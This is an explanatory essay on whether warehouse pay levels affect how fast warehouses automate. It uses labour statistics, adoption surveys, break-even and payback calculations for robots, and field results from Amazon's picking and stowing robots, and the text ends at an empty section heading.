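# Whether wage levels affect the pace of warehouse automation

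## Warehouse work, its robots and the question about pay

Warehouse automation is the use of machines for work that people would otherwise do by hand in the buildings where companies receive, store and ship goods. Automated guided vehicles, which are driverless carriers that usually follow a set route, date from the 1950s, and automated storage racks for pallets date from the 1960s. People still do most of the work in most warehouses, and economists, labour researchers and managers disagree about why. Some think warehouse workers have cost too little for robots to pay off, while others think the robots have not been good enough and pay has little to do with it. Which view is right affects what a higher minimum wage would do to the jobs of well over a million people in the United States alone.

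### One order, from dock to dock

An online order might contain a phone cable and a bottle of shampoo. Both products first reach the warehouse on pallets in a truck. At the receiving dock, workers unload the pallets by hand or with a forklift, break them into smaller loads, check for damage and scan the barcodes. Workers then put each product in a storage location, a step called stowing. Some warehouses keep a fixed place for every product, others put goods wherever there is room, and others group together products that sell at a similar rate.

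When the customer's order arrives, someone has to collect, or "pick", the cable and the shampoo from storage. Without machines, a worker walks the aisles with a cart and gathers either one order at a time or a batch of orders that someone separates afterwards. Picking single items instead of whole cases or pallets is called piece picking. A packer then boxes the two items, other workers sort the parcel by destination (often in a separate building), and loaders put it on an outbound truck.

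Picking takes more time than any other step in warehouse work, according to *Why Policymakers Should Support Robotic Automation to Solve the Productivity Crunch*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that wants more automation. Workers spend much of that time walking. Unloading and sorting also need a lot of labour in the centres that serve online shoppers.

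### The machines

Conveyors carry boxes and bins between areas of the building, and sorters divert each parcel towards the right truck. Automated storage systems are dense racks with computer-controlled cranes, shuttles or carousels that put away and fetch bins or pallets. These systems save space as well as labour. ITIF cites an estimate by Prologis, a real estate firm, that fully fixed systems can use space up to 50% more efficiently, which is worth most where land is expensive.

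Goods-to-person systems bring shelves or bins to a standing worker, who still picks the items by hand. Amazon's fulfilment centre in Kent, Washington, uses one. *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026) describes mobile robots, "pods" of inventory, workstations and automatic packing machines in a building that can handle more than a million items a day. These systems can save a lot of labour. In 2012 the consulting firm MWPVL studied centres that used robots from Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought that year. MWPVL estimated, according to ITIF, that workers there were two to three times as productive as in warehouses where pickers fed a conveyor, and five times as productive as in those where they pushed carts.

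Mobile carts are a lighter form of automation. The worker still walks to the shelves, but a small robot follows or waits at a meeting point, then carries the load away.

Robotic arms can take over piece picking itself. Amazon's Sparrow, for instance, selects one item from a group, lifts it by suction and places it in a bin. Truck unloaders work at the dock. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, an arm with a vision system, can move up to 800 cases an hour, each weighing up to 50 pounds, from a trailer to a conveyor. Other machines build a box or envelope around an order, and humanoid robots carry containers between stations.

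A warehouse can buy these machines separately, and they replace different work. Goods-to-person robots eliminate the walking but still leave the picking to a person, whereas a robotic arm that picks well enough replaces the picker. A rise in pay could therefore make one machine worth buying without changing the case for another.

### Pay and jobs

The US warehousing and storage industry employed about 1,839,200 people in October 2026, according to the preliminary count in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Warehousing and Storage*. Average pay in September was $26.87 an hour, and $26.02 for production and nonsupervisory staff. Ostertag (2026) reports in *Robot Purchases in North American Warehousing Industry Totaled $1.2B* that average pay in June, not adjusted for inflation, was 5% higher than a year earlier and 41% higher than a decade earlier.

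The occupations closest to the steps above earn less than those averages:

| Occupation in warehousing and storage | Jobs, 2025 | Median hourly pay, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stock clerks and order fillers | 457,740 | $21.49 |
| Hand labourers and freight movers | 433,060 | $22.06 |
| Forklift and industrial truck operators | 286,750 | $23.16 |
| Shipping, receiving and traffic clerks | 89,090 | $22.42 |

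Order fillers and hand movers together hold nearly half of the industry's jobs. The gap between their median pay and the industry average comes partly from timing and partly from overtime, which only the monthly industry average includes. A picking robot would save a picker's pay, however, so $21.49 is a better starting point for estimating its savings than the industry average of $26.87.

The full cost of labour per hour worked includes the wage, benefits, payroll taxes, recruitment, training and injuries. Turnover and injuries make this cost unusually high in warehouses. *Following the demand* (Schmidt, 2022) reported turnover of 49% in 2021. At that rate, a warehouse has to find and train roughly one new worker a year for every two jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 4.8 recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2024, most of which led to days off, lighter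 duties or a transfer.

These official figures cover establishments that store goods without selling them, so they can miss warehouse work that statisticians classify as retail. Data on equipment spending have the same problem. ITIF found that the warehousing industry's spending on robotic equipment rose from $52 million in 2018 to $113 million in 2021, but warned that the total leaves out what online retailers spend on their own facilities.

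### How many warehouses have robots

Nobody has a clean answer. Estimates run from under 3% to over half, mostly because they count different things.

A federal survey of businesses gives a low estimate of robot use. *Critical and Emerging Technologies by U.S. Businesses* (Kindlon, Rhodes and Anderson, 2024) reported that 2.5% of transport and warehousing firms used autonomous systems or robotics at least "a little" in 2021, almost the same as the 2.4% for all industries. This figure is a weak guide to warehouses because the category includes trucking companies, airlines and couriers, and because the survey counts firms, so a company with one small depot counts as much as a company with hundreds of large ones. Across all industries, about 33% of firms with 25,000 or more employees used robots.

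The survey figures also depend on how the question was worded. *The Robots Nobody Bought*, an essay on the following year's survey, reports that 1.3% of all US firms used robots in production. The later question was narrower, so the fall from 2.4% to 1.3% does not show that firms gave up their robots.

Trade surveys report higher rates of robot use. In Supply Chain Management Review's *2026 Intralogistics Robotics Study*, 52% of respondents already ran robots and another 32% planned to within three years. But people who answer a robotics survey in a trade magazine are not a random sample, and many of them do not run warehouses. Robotics 24/7's *2024 Intralogistics Robotics Survey* drew 216 respondents, of whom 32% worked in manufacturing and only 15% in transport or warehousing services. A survey by MIT and the equipment maker Mecalux found a similar share, with 56.4% of warehouses using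 automated picking systems. Automated Warehouse's *Mecalux, MIT study shows warehouse automation expands the workforce* shows that this category also includes storage shuttles and "pick-to-light" displays, lamps that show a human picker where to reach.

The most useful figure for buildings is a forecast by the market research firm Interact Analysis, reported by CFO Dive, that 26% of warehouses would be automated by 2027, up from 14% a decade earlier. The share with robots is probably lower, since not all automation involves robots. A reasonable working estimate for late 2026 is that about a quarter of warehouses have some automation and fewer have robots, though this could be far off.

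ITIF cites an older figure from the federal survey for 2020, in which 85% of transport and warehousing companies neither used nor tested robots. Most of the other 15% did not have robots either, because the survey also offered "don't know" as an answer. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Use of business technologies by non-product innovating companies, by type* reports that, across all industries, 12.6% of firms without new products gave that answer about robotics and 0.7% used robots. The center's *Use of touchscreens/ kiosks for customer interface* shows that 13.5% of transport and warehousing firms did not know whether they used touchscreens. If a similar share was unsure about robots, only about 2% of the sector's firms were using or testing them in 2020, which fits the 2.5% for 2021.

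### What "the pace of automation" can mean

Adoption means that a firm buys or rents automation technology that already exists. Invention means creating new automation technology, and researchers often measure it by counting patents. For example, Boston Dynamics invented the Stretch robot, announced a prototype in 2021 and put it on sale in March 2022. DHL Supply Chain, the first customer, adopted it under a $15 million agreement.

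One way to measure the pace of automation is by when firms buy their first robots, which business surveys record well. The Census Bureau (2025) asked firms in all sectors when they had adopted robotics, and found no significant difference between the shares for the periods it compared from 2016 to 2022. It also found that saving labour was a leading motive for adoption, but not the only one. About half (50.8%) wanted to automate tasks that people had been doing, while nearly as many wanted better processes (43.6%) or better goods and services (41.8%), and the differences between these shares were not statistically significant.

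The number of robots in warehouses can rise steeply even in years when hardly any new firms start using them. A firm becomes an adopter with its first robot, and its later purchases don't change the share of adopters. Amazon, with more than 750,000 robots by ITIF's count, is one adopter. Higher pay might therefore lead existing users to buy more robots without leading any new firms to start using them.

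The rate of invention is a separate matter because the inventors are mostly not warehouse operators. Only 0.3% of transport and warehousing firms (496 of 165,454) performed or funded robotics research in 2021, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Companies performing or funding autonomous systems and robotics technology R&D, by industry*. Amazon designs its own robots, but most operators buy from specialists. Warehouse pay can influence those specialists only indirectly, through what they expect customers to spend to save an hour of labour, and any effect would take years to appear. The theory of induced innovation holds that the prices or scarcity of labour and capital steer what people invent. A study that follows purchases for two years after a wage rise could find no effect even if that theory is correct.

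Economists usually express the strength of such effects as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another. Suppose the elasticity of robot adoption with respect to pay were 2. A 10% rise in pay would then go with a 20% rise in adoption. That rise is relative to the existing level, so if 10% of warehouses had robots before, 12% would have them afterwards, not 30%. Where few firms already have robots, even a large elasticity can mean few extra robots.

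### The two positions

One view is that low pay delays automation. A firm buys a machine only when it costs less than the workers it would replace, so the firm waits longer when the full cost of labour is lower. If this is right, higher pay brings purchases forward. ITIF has urged Congress to raise the federal minimum wage to at least $12 an hour, and to index it to inflation, so that warehouses will invest in automation.

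On the other view, the timing of automation depends on technical readiness, meaning how fast, reliably and generally a robot performs a task in a working warehouse. If so, paying pickers a few dollars an hour more or less would change the timing very little. No likely wage makes a robot worth buying until it can handle the real mix of products, and after that firms will want it even where pay is modest. Reaching that point may be slow. Matt Beane, who studies technology management at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Schmidt that the first 20 to 40 years of deploying new automated technology bring "dramatic, excessive and widespread waste".

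## The case that low pay delays automation

A warehouse that pays its pickers little has less to gain from replacing them, so it can be rational to go years without buying a robot that works. In *How Low-Paying Jobs and Weak Safety Nets Reduce Innovation and Productivity* (2017), the economics writer Ryan Avent used this idea to explain why productivity growth was weak despite impressive new technology. He thought the technology was good enough, but that firms with cheap workers had little reason to use it. He gave warehouses as an example of what firms leave alone until something forces them to change.

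Avent argued that computing had become very cheap but reorganising a business around it was still slow, costly and uncertain, and that firms put that work off while labour was cheap. In his account, the steam engine spread in a similar way. At first it was profitable only in the few places where workers were expensive and energy was cheap. Engineers improved it there, firms learned how to make money with it, and eventually it was worth using where labour cost less. If robots follow this path, low pay delays both individual firms' purchases and the improvements that come from use.

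### What warehouse managers said

Avent offered no data on warehouses, but *The Future of Warehouse Work* (2019), by Beth Gutelius and Nik Theodore of the University of Illinois at Chicago, concluded that many managers would delay investing in new systems as long as wages stayed relatively low. The report drew on 29 interviews held between November 2018 and March 2019, including with consultants, retailers, technology suppliers and people at third-party logistics firms, which run warehouses for other companies. Many low-tech warehouses were handling extra orders by adding shifts and overtime.

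Pay was only part of their account. They said that labour problems, rising rents and customers' demand for faster delivery push warehouses towards new technology. The most common complaint about labour was the difficulty of finding workers rather than what they cost. The obstacles they identified were unpredictable order volumes, outsourcing on short contracts, attachment to existing equipment and ways of working, and robots that were not yet good enough. A third of warehouses also lacked the software that tracks stock and coordinates orders. Many other technologies need this software, so these warehouses would have to pay for a new computer system as well as the robot.

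The interviews are good evidence that people in the industry reason the way Avent described, but weak evidence on how long the delay lasts, since the researchers did not compare high-paying warehouses with similar low-paying ones. Warehousing also has thin profit margins, which left operators with little room to raise pay and little money for machines, so low pay and old equipment could appear together even if neither caused the other.

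Gutelius and Theodore pointed to a possible test. They thought that if unemployment rose, employers might find workers easily enough to stop looking for technical fixes.

### The same premise on both sides of the minimum-wage debate

ITIF calls for a higher minimum wage, arguing that some firms do not buy robots because low wages make the payback period, the years of savings needed to recover the cost, too long. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, apparently published in 2017, accepts the same premise but opposes a higher minimum wage because it is in effect "a subsidy for substituting machines for labour". A 2025 Cato research brief by Amrita Nain and Yan Wang linked minimum-wage increases to more automation patents and warned that low-skilled workers would suffer.

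ITIF and the Cato commentary disagree about what happens after firms automate. ITIF expects higher output per worker and no fall in total employment. The Cato commentary accepts that machines create some other jobs, so the net loss might be small, but expects young and less skilled people to lose the entry-level work in which they learn punctuality and customer service. It also objects that a wage floor can make a firm buy a machine before the machine is cheap and good enough to be worth buying otherwise, and that customers then pay part of the cost.

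Both sides start from the same economic reasoning, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, offers some direct support from factories. It found that a 10% higher minimum wage raised robot adoption by roughly 8% relative to its mean.

Even if low pay does delay automation, ITIF's proposed minimum of $12 an hour would probably do little in warehouses today. The federal minimum is $7.25, but many states and cities set higher ones. Bourne and Miller (2026), in *Ro Khanna's "$25" Minimum Wage Bill*, calculated that the average minimum facing working-age Americans was already $12.13 in January 2026. ITIF acknowledged that warehouse pay averaged $23.71 in April 2023, far above its proposal, and its argument depended on employers also raising the pay of people who earn somewhat more than the minimum. Those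 raises might matter in low-wage areas, but they are unlikely to change the median order filler's pay of $21.49.

A larger increase in the minimum wage would affect more of the industry. The main provision of the bill that Bourne and Miller criticise would set the federal minimum at two-thirds of national median hourly pay, a level they put at $16.34 for 2025 and about $20.22 for 2031. They expect layoffs or less hiring in industries such as warehousing, where output per worker has fallen since 2010, and this objection does not depend on warehouses automating.

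### When a robot is worth buying

The economic reasoning that the two think tanks share has a precise form. Joseph Zeira, an economist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, set out a model of it in *Workers, machines, and economic growth* (1998). The innovations in that model reduce the labour needed for production but require more capital, and only countries with high productivity adopt them. Zeira (2006), in *Machines as Engines of Growth*, later gave the condition for a single producer, who replaces workers with a machine when

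$$R\,m \le R\,k + w\,l$$

The producer compares the cost of the machine, *Rm*, with the cost of the workers and their tools, *wl* + *Rk*. Here *m* is the capital tied up in the machine, *k* is the capital the manual method needs (in a warehouse, things like carts and hand scanners), *l* is the labour that method needs, *w* is the wage and *R* is the cost of a unit of capital per period. A lower wage reduces the cost of the manual method, so the machine has to be cheaper before anyone buys it.

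Newer work applies the comparison to tasks instead of whole products. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) reviews the "task model", in which production consists of many tasks and firms can assign each one to workers or to capital. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023) shows that automating a task saves money when labour costs more than a machine for that task. The comparison is per unit of work. A picker who costs $24 an hour and picks 90 items an hour costs about 27 cents per item. A robot arm that picks only 45 items an hour would still cost less per item if its total cost, including purchase, were below $12 an hour.

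The task model is also compatible with the rival view that technical readiness sets the pace. Restrepo represents a machine that nobody can yet build as one with an infinite cost, so no wage is high enough to justify buying it. To simplify the mathematics, he then assumes that when the machine arrives, it is good enough for firms to automate every task it can do. Under that assumption, ordinary differences in pay don't affect timing. Pay does matter when a machine works but costs only slightly more or less than the workers.

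For a robot that lasts several years, the rule is to buy when

$$w > \frac{aP + u}{h}$$

where *w* is now the full labour cost per hour, *P* is the installed price of the robot, *u* is yearly upkeep and *h* is the number of worker-hours the robot replaces in a year. The factor *a* spreads the price over the robot's life with interest. At interest rate *r* over *n* years it is

$$a = \frac{r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

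The right-hand side of the rule is the break-even labour cost, the full hourly labour cost above which the robot is cheaper than the workers. The robot's price should be reduced by the cost of any manual equipment the firm no longer has to buy, as in Zeira's version.

An illustrative robot costs $250,000 installed, lasts seven years, needs $25,000 of upkeep a year and replaces 4,000 worker-hours a year, or about one worker on each of two shifts. Spreading the price over seven years at 10% interest gives $51,351 a year. Upkeep brings the total to $76,351, and dividing by 4,000 hours gives a break-even labour cost of $19.09 an hour.

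That number changes a lot with the way the warehouse uses the robot:

| Case | Break-even labour cost per hour |
|---|---|
| Two shifts, 10% interest | $19.09 |
| One shift (2,000 hours replaced) | $38.18 |
| Two shifts, but the robot does only 80% of the work | $23.86 |
| Two shifts, 5% interest | $17.05 |
| Two shifts, 15% interest | $21.27 |

Running one shift instead of two doubles the break-even cost. Pay rarely differs by nearly that much between American warehouses, so a busy warehouse with modest pay can have a better reason to automate than a quiet one with high pay. The break-even cost also depends on the robot's reliability, and rises by a quarter if workers still have to do a fifth of the job.

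The interest rate matters less, but cutting it from 10% to 5% strengthens the case for buying this robot as much as a 12% rise in full labour cost would. ITIF also wants Congress to let firms deduct the whole cost of equipment from taxable income in the first year and to restore a tax credit for buying machinery. These changes would make robots cheaper without changing anyone's pay.

The $19.09 break-even point applies to the full hourly cost of labour, not just the wage. A picker on $18 an hour is below it on the wage alone, but if other employment costs added 25%, the picker would cost $22.50 and the robot would save money. Staff turnover adds to these costs, so two warehouses with identical wages can face different decisions if one has to replace half its staff and train the newcomers every year.

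### Payback periods

Managers often judge a machine by its payback period. The simple version, which ignores interest, is the installed price divided by the yearly labour saving after subtracting upkeep costs.

| Full labour cost per hour | Yearly saving after upkeep | Simple payback | Yearly gain or loss after spreading the price with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16 | $39,000 | 6.4 years | −$12,351 |
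| $24 | $71,000 | 3.5 years | +$19,649 |
| $32 | $103,000 | 2.4 years | +$51,649 |

At a wage of $16 an hour, the savings from the robot cover its price shortly before it wears out, but the firm still loses money because it could have earned interest on the $250,000. At $24 an hour the robot is profitable, but a manager who required it to recover its cost within two years would reject it.

Such a manager would not buy this robot until the full labour cost reached $37.50, almost twice the true break-even figure. With a three-year limit, the threshold would be $27.08. ITIF thinks many firms put short-term profit ahead of investments that would pay off over their full life. If so, some warehouses could already save money with robots but would not buy them until pay rose substantially. A firm with a strict payback limit still responds to pay, but only once pay is much higher than the rule suggests.

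### Buying and renting

Real prices vary too much for one example to represent them. Sacra's *$180M/year ecomm Roomba for logistics & fulfillment*, a 2026 profile of the robot maker Locus Robotics, puts the upfront price of a Kiva-type goods-to-person system at $5 million to $10 million. The profile reports that Locus rents out mobile carts for about $2,000 per robot per month, including hardware, software, maintenance and support.

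The large system pays off only in a large warehouse. Suppose it costs $5 million and also lasts seven years, with 10% interest and yearly upkeep equal to 10% of its price. It then costs about $1.53 million a year. At a full labour cost of $24 an hour, it breaks even if it replaces about 32 full-time workers, and at $19.20 it has to replace about 40. When pay is lower, a warehouse must therefore be larger to justify the system. This wage difference wouldn't change the decision at a site that could save 60 workers or at one that could save only 20.

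For the carts, Sacra estimates that pickers go from about 90 items an hour to about 180 because they no longer walk 8 to 12 miles a shift. One picker with carts can thus do the work of two without them, and each hour of assisted picking saves an hour of labour. Whether that covers the rent depends on how many robots each picker needs:

| Robots per picker | Rent per hour saved, one shift | Rent per hour saved, two shifts |
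|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11.54 | $5.77 |
| 2 | $23.08 | $11.54 |
| 3 | $34.62 | $17.31 |

These figures assume 40 hours a week per shift and enough orders to keep the faster pickers busy. Renting robots would save money almost anywhere in American warehousing with one robot per picker, but in very few places with three robots per picker and a single shift. Wages could affect the decision in cases between these, such as two robots per picker on one shift.

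Robot rental contracts vary. *Robots on payroll*, by the picking-robot maker Brightpick, describes an installation fee of about 5–10% of the purchase price, followed by a fixed monthly charge for each robot. Other suppliers charge for each item the robot handles. In FreightWaves' *Rent-a-robot concept delivers affordable automation to warehouse operators*, experts say a fee per transaction can suit high-volume users because the cost per item can fall as volume grows. They warn that a fixed fee may be poor value if half the robots stand idle half the time. The warehouse then uses only three-quarters of the robot-hours it pays for, so each useful hour costs a third more.

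Locus Robotics' *Robots-as-a-Service* says that renting shortens the time to a return on investment "from years to months". That is plausible, but it doesn't mean the robot is cheaper. Suppose the maker of the $250,000 robot rented it out for exactly its yearly cost of $76,351, plus an installation fee of 5–10% of the price. A warehouse with a full labour cost of $24 would recover the fee in about 8 to 15 months, compared with 3.5 years for a purchase. But the fee would make the break-even labour cost slightly higher than for a purchase, so a warehouse that pays $16 should still not rent the robot.

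Renting robots mainly helps firms that were short of cash or had strict payback limits. Fewer of these firms would turn down a robot that saves money, so their decisions should follow the break-even rule more closely. That could make adoption more sensitive to pay.

### From a pay gap to a delay

The break-even rule can also show how long low pay delays a purchase. Suppose two warehouses are identical except that full labour costs are $24 an hour at one and $19.20 at the other. If a robot's break-even labour cost is $30 an hour today, neither warehouse buys it. If that figure falls continuously at 8% a year as robots improve, it reaches $24 after about 2.8 years and $19.20 after about 5.6, so the low-paying warehouse buys about 2.8 years later.

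The starting point of $30 turns out not to matter. If the break-even cost starts at *B* and falls at rate *d*, it is *B*e^(−*dt*) after *t* years, and a warehouse with labour cost *w* buys when the two are equal, at *t* = ln(*B*/*w*)/*d*. Subtracting one warehouse's date from the other's removes *B*:

$$\text{delay} = \frac{\ln(w_{\text{high}}/w_{\text{low}})}{d}$$

The same formula gives the number of years by which a lasting 10% rise in full labour cost would bring a purchase forward.

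| Yearly fall in break-even cost | Delay at $19.20 compared with $24 | Effect of a 10% rise in labour cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11.2 years | 4.8 years earlier |
| 8% | 2.8 years | 1.2 years earlier |
| 30% | 0.7 years | 0.3 years earlier |

People who accept the same rule for when to buy robots can still disagree about how much pay affects the timing. Those who think robots are improving slowly should expect pay to shift adoption by years, while those who think robots are improving quickly should expect a shift of a few months.

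Improvement here includes replacing more hours of work as well as a lower price, since either reduces the break-even cost. If a picking arm went from doing 40% of a picker's work to 80% in two years at the same price, its break-even cost would halve, a rate of about 35% a year, and the delay between our two warehouses would shrink to about eight months. Conveyors and storage cranes are mature technologies, so they probably sit nearer the top of the table than new picking arms do.

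Rising pay shortens the delay too. If both warehouses raise pay at rate *g*, the denominator becomes *d* + *g*, because the wage rises while the break-even cost falls. Average US warehouse pay rose 41% over the past decade, or about 3.4% a year. If pay kept growing at that rate and robots' break-even cost fell by 2% a year, both before adjusting for inflation, the delay would be 4.1 years instead of 11.2.

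The formula no longer holds if the break-even cost stops falling. In the $250,000 example, upkeep alone costs $6.25 per hour of labor replaced, so even a free robot would not save money for a warehouse paying less than that. If the break-even cost settled at $20, the warehouse paying $24 would buy the robot and the one paying $19.20 never would.

It also treats the speed of improvement as fixed, which Avent would dispute. If robots improve because firms use them, low pay across a whole economy slows that improvement for everyone. Low pay at one warehouse barely slows it, because robot makers can learn from customers elsewhere. A study comparing high-paying and low-paying sites at the same time would miss this effect, because both sites can buy the same robots. Pay could then have a larger effect on the industry than on any one firm.

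In Zeira's model, using machines raises wages in the work that remains, which makes more machines worth buying. By contrast, Avent thinks displaced workers compete for the remaining low-skilled jobs and hold pay down, which weakens the incentive to automate further. The operator of a single warehouse can ignore these effects because its own purchases hardly change local pay, but they matter for any forecast that assumes wages will keep rising.

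### Why firms wait even when a robot pays

Firms may wait to buy a robot even after it becomes cheaper than their workers. Gutelius and Theodore found that the available technologies improve each year and mostly get cheaper, so some companies put off buying to get the next version or a lower price.

Suppose the price of the $250,000 robot will fall by 10% a year, and the firm will replace it every seven years. By waiting a year, the firm gives up a year of savings but pays less for this robot and for every later one. Buying now is better only if the full labour cost is above $22.82, compared with $19.09 when the price is steady. If the price will fall by 20% a year, the threshold is $27.26. At either rate, a warehouse with a labour cost of $21 would save money with the robot today but would do better to wait.

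Waiting for improvements delays purchases at both high-paying and low-paying warehouses. If both expect the same improvements, waiting doesn't necessarily widen the gap between them.

A buyer also risks owning a machine that nobody supports. In 2019 Amazon, which by then owned Kiva, ended support for the Kiva robots that other companies had bought. One interviewee whose company had used them told Gutelius and Theodore that even a seemingly perfect start-up "may be something else within five years".

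Uncertain demand is a separate obstacle to automation, because a firm can send temporary workers home but cannot get back the money it spent installing equipment. One interviewee's warehouse had ten times its normal volume during the holiday season. Its conveyors could not handle that volume, so managers switched to a largely manual process and hired hundreds of people.

Suppose a firm with a full labour cost of $28 an hour is equally likely to have strong or weak demand, and will know which within a year. The $250,000 robot replaces 4,000 hours a year if demand is strong and 2,000 if it is weak. The average is 3,000, which gives a break-even labour cost of $25.45. The firm's labour cost is above that, but it should still wait, assuming that it could not resell the robot or move it to another site. Waiting costs the firm one year's gain of $35,649 if demand is strong, but if demand is weak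 it avoids a loss of $20,351 a year for seven years, worth about $99,000 today. Buying at once is better only when the full labour cost is above about $33.

Higher pay can lead warehouses to stop delaying automation, but it may have to rise well beyond the point at which buying the machines would break even. A modest increase might produce no purchases while managers are unsure how much work they will have, and several once they know.

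Renting reduces the problem, since a warehouse can return robots it no longer needs. A vice president at a large logistics firm told Gutelius and Theodore that leased, movable machines let the company think about automation differently, especially when another of its sites could use them. The robot's owner takes on the risk instead, though, and has to cover it through the rent. Many warehouses also want extra robots in the same few months before the holidays, and Gutelius and Theodore warned that larger operators might get them first, leaving smaller ones short.

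## The case that technical readiness sets the pace

A picker in a warehouse without machines walks to the shelf and takes the item off it. Amazon has used robots to eliminate the walking since it bought Kiva in 2012, but in late 2026 people still do most of the picking by hand. Engineers could build a robot that moved shelves long before one that could take a bottle of shampoo out of a crowded bin. Pay can't explain why the walking was automated first, because the same worker earned the same hourly wage for both tasks.

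Many people who build warehouse robots attribute the timing of automation to technical readiness. Hudson, Hooks and colleagues wrote in *Stow* (2025) that the variety of items and the demand for high speed and few defects had "prohibited" robots from putting goods onto Amazon's fabric shelves. Li, Keipour and colleagues, who worked on a different Amazon robot, wrote in *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) that picking from cluttered piles had "only recently" become robust enough for large-scale use. Some economists also stress the supply of technology. David Autor of MIT argued in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) that machines struggle with work that relies on tacit know-how. He gave the example of Kiva's robots, which move shelves across a level floor while people handle the goods.

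In the strongest version of this view, firms do compare costs, but a robot for a given task is too slow or unreliable for many years to be worth using at any realistic wage. It then improves quickly until nearly every large warehouse operator would want one, so pay would affect the decision only during the short period in between. Engineers may be inclined to see technical obstacles because their job is to remove them, but the claim can be checked against their field results.

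### From whole shelves to single items

Kiva's robots avoid the problem of grasping. A low robot drives under a set of shelves, called a pod, lifts it and carries it to a person who picks the products, as *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers* (2023) describes. The robots navigate by a grid of markers on the floor, and they never have to recognise a product because they only lift pods.

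Amazon kept improving these machines. According to *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site 虎嗅网, a model called Hercules reached six European warehouses within three months in 2017. It could carry about 567 kilograms and had half as many parts as the robot it replaced.

Amazon's Robin, introduced in 2021, is a robotic arm that uses suction cups to lift parcels from a pile on a conveyor and place them on mobile robots. Parcels are easier to pick up than products because they are mostly boxes and envelopes, and because Robin can take whichever one looks easiest. A parcel may still lie under another, so Li and colleagues trained a model on more than 394,000 real picks to predict which attempts would succeed. In a production test, picks chosen using the model succeeded 93.73% of the time, compared with 92.28% for the best conventional method. That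 cut the failure rate by about a fifth. By then Robin had handled more than two billion parcels.

Sparrow, from 2022, picks up individual products before they are packed. In a storage system that Amazon opened in Houston in 2023, people take ordered items from containers, and Sparrow then gathers the leftover stock so that full containers go back into storage. The products vary far more than parcels do, but Sparrow reaches into an open container from above, where it has room to move and gravity helps keep the other items in place.

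Vulcan stows and picks items in the fabric pods, work that Kiva left to people, and uses separate machines for the two tasks. In May 2025, 13 years after buying Kiva, Amazon announced that both machines had completed a pilot. Amazon Science's *How Amazon’s Vulcan robots use touch to plan and execute motions* describes them as ready for beta testing.

### Why a crowded bin is hard

An Amazon pod is about 2.5 metres tall, with many small fabric bins on each side. A typical bin holds two to eight items, usually of different kinds, and one building may stock millions of products. Elastic bands across the front of each bin keep items from falling out while the pod moves, and a raised lip runs along the bottom.

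*Vulcan Pick* (Park, Kulick and colleagues, 2025) describes what a robot has to do to take one item out of a bin. One arm hooks and lifts the bands in front of the items, pulling with up to 70 newtons of force without crushing anything behind them. A camera on a second arm photographs the bin, and software finds the edges of each object. The software then matches the objects to stored pictures to find the right one, which is difficult if the bin holds black earbuds and white earbuds in nearly identical packaging.

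The software next generates about 1,000 possible suction points for each object and discards those where the arm would hit something or the cup would not seal. Many items stand with a narrow edge facing outwards, like books on a shelf, so the cup has very little to hold. If a good point exists, the arm pulls the item to the middle of the bin, lifts it over the lip and draws it out onto a small conveyor.

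When an arm pulls an object sideways out of a shelf, friction can drag its neighbours along, and they fall once they pass the edge. Robin and Sparrow mostly avoid this problem because they lift objects straight up while gravity holds the neighbours down. Vulcan pulls items sideways, so its camera tracks every item in the bin ten times a second. If the item being picked slips off the cup, the software plans a new attempt from the item's new position. If a neighbour is about to fall out, the arm pushes it back.

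Roboticists had been working on simpler versions of this task for a decade. Amazon ran a public contest from 2015 to 2017, and 26 teams entered the first one. Correll, Bekris and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge*, judged that the technology was mature enough to "explore" automating simple warehouse tasks. The 2016 winner stowed about 100 items an hour, compared with about 400 for a person. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) called picking varied objects from cluttered spaces an open problem. The 2017 winner gripped the item on 72% of its attempts, which took 30 seconds each. Half of the products came from a set the teams had received before the competition, and the teams got the other half 45 minutes before each run.

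### What Vulcan achieved in a working warehouse

Park and colleagues ran Vulcan's picking station in an active warehouse from October 2024 to March 2025. They published detailed results for the last three months, when the warehouse sent it 6,561 requests:

| What happened to the request | Number | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Robot picked the item | 4,690 | 71.5% |
| Robot tried to pick the item and failed | 467 | 7.1% |
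| Software found no safe way to pick it | 1,246 | 19.0% |
| Robot tried to open the bands and failed | 93 | 1.4% |
| Software found no safe way to open the bands | 24 | 0.4% |
| System failure | 41 | 0.6% |

The team emphasises a success rate of 90.9%, which covers only the 5,157 requests in which the robot tried to take the item. In another 19.4% of requests, the software found no acceptable plan for the bands or the item, and the work went to a person. The robot completed 71.5% of everything that reached the station.

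The robot's 71.5% success rate covers only the easier requests, because Amazon's software checks photographs of the bins in advance and sends unsuitable items to people. Before the team added this filter, the robot found no way to pick the item in more than 60% of requests. The team designed the station to handle up to 80% of customer requests. If the station accepted 80% of requests and the robot completed 71.5% of those, the robot would do about 57% of all picks.

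The station was also slow overall, averaging roughly 15 requests an hour. It handled more than 12,000 in six months, running about six hours a day on weekdays. That average is a poor guide to its top speed, because the first months went mainly on connecting it to the warehouse's software and it had only one picking arm until February.

Vulcan's stowing robot did better, succeeding in 85.9% of the 100,000 attempts that Hudson and colleagues analysed. In another 9.3% the robot failed but kept hold of the item and could try again, and 4.8% ended in a defect, usually an item on the floor. In March 2025 each robot stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for a person on the same floor. One person checks and loads items for three robots, so an hour of that person's work supports about 672 stows instead of 243.

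Stowing is easier than picking because the robot can choose among items and bins. It can hold up to 32 items ready, put any of them into any of up to 52 bins, and send away a pod that has no good space. A picking robot has to get one particular item out of one particular bin. The two robots worked on the same kind of pods, for the same employer, at about the same time, and the stowing robot was much closer to matching a person. This supports the readiness view in the same way as the contrast with Kiva does.

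### What a failed pick costs

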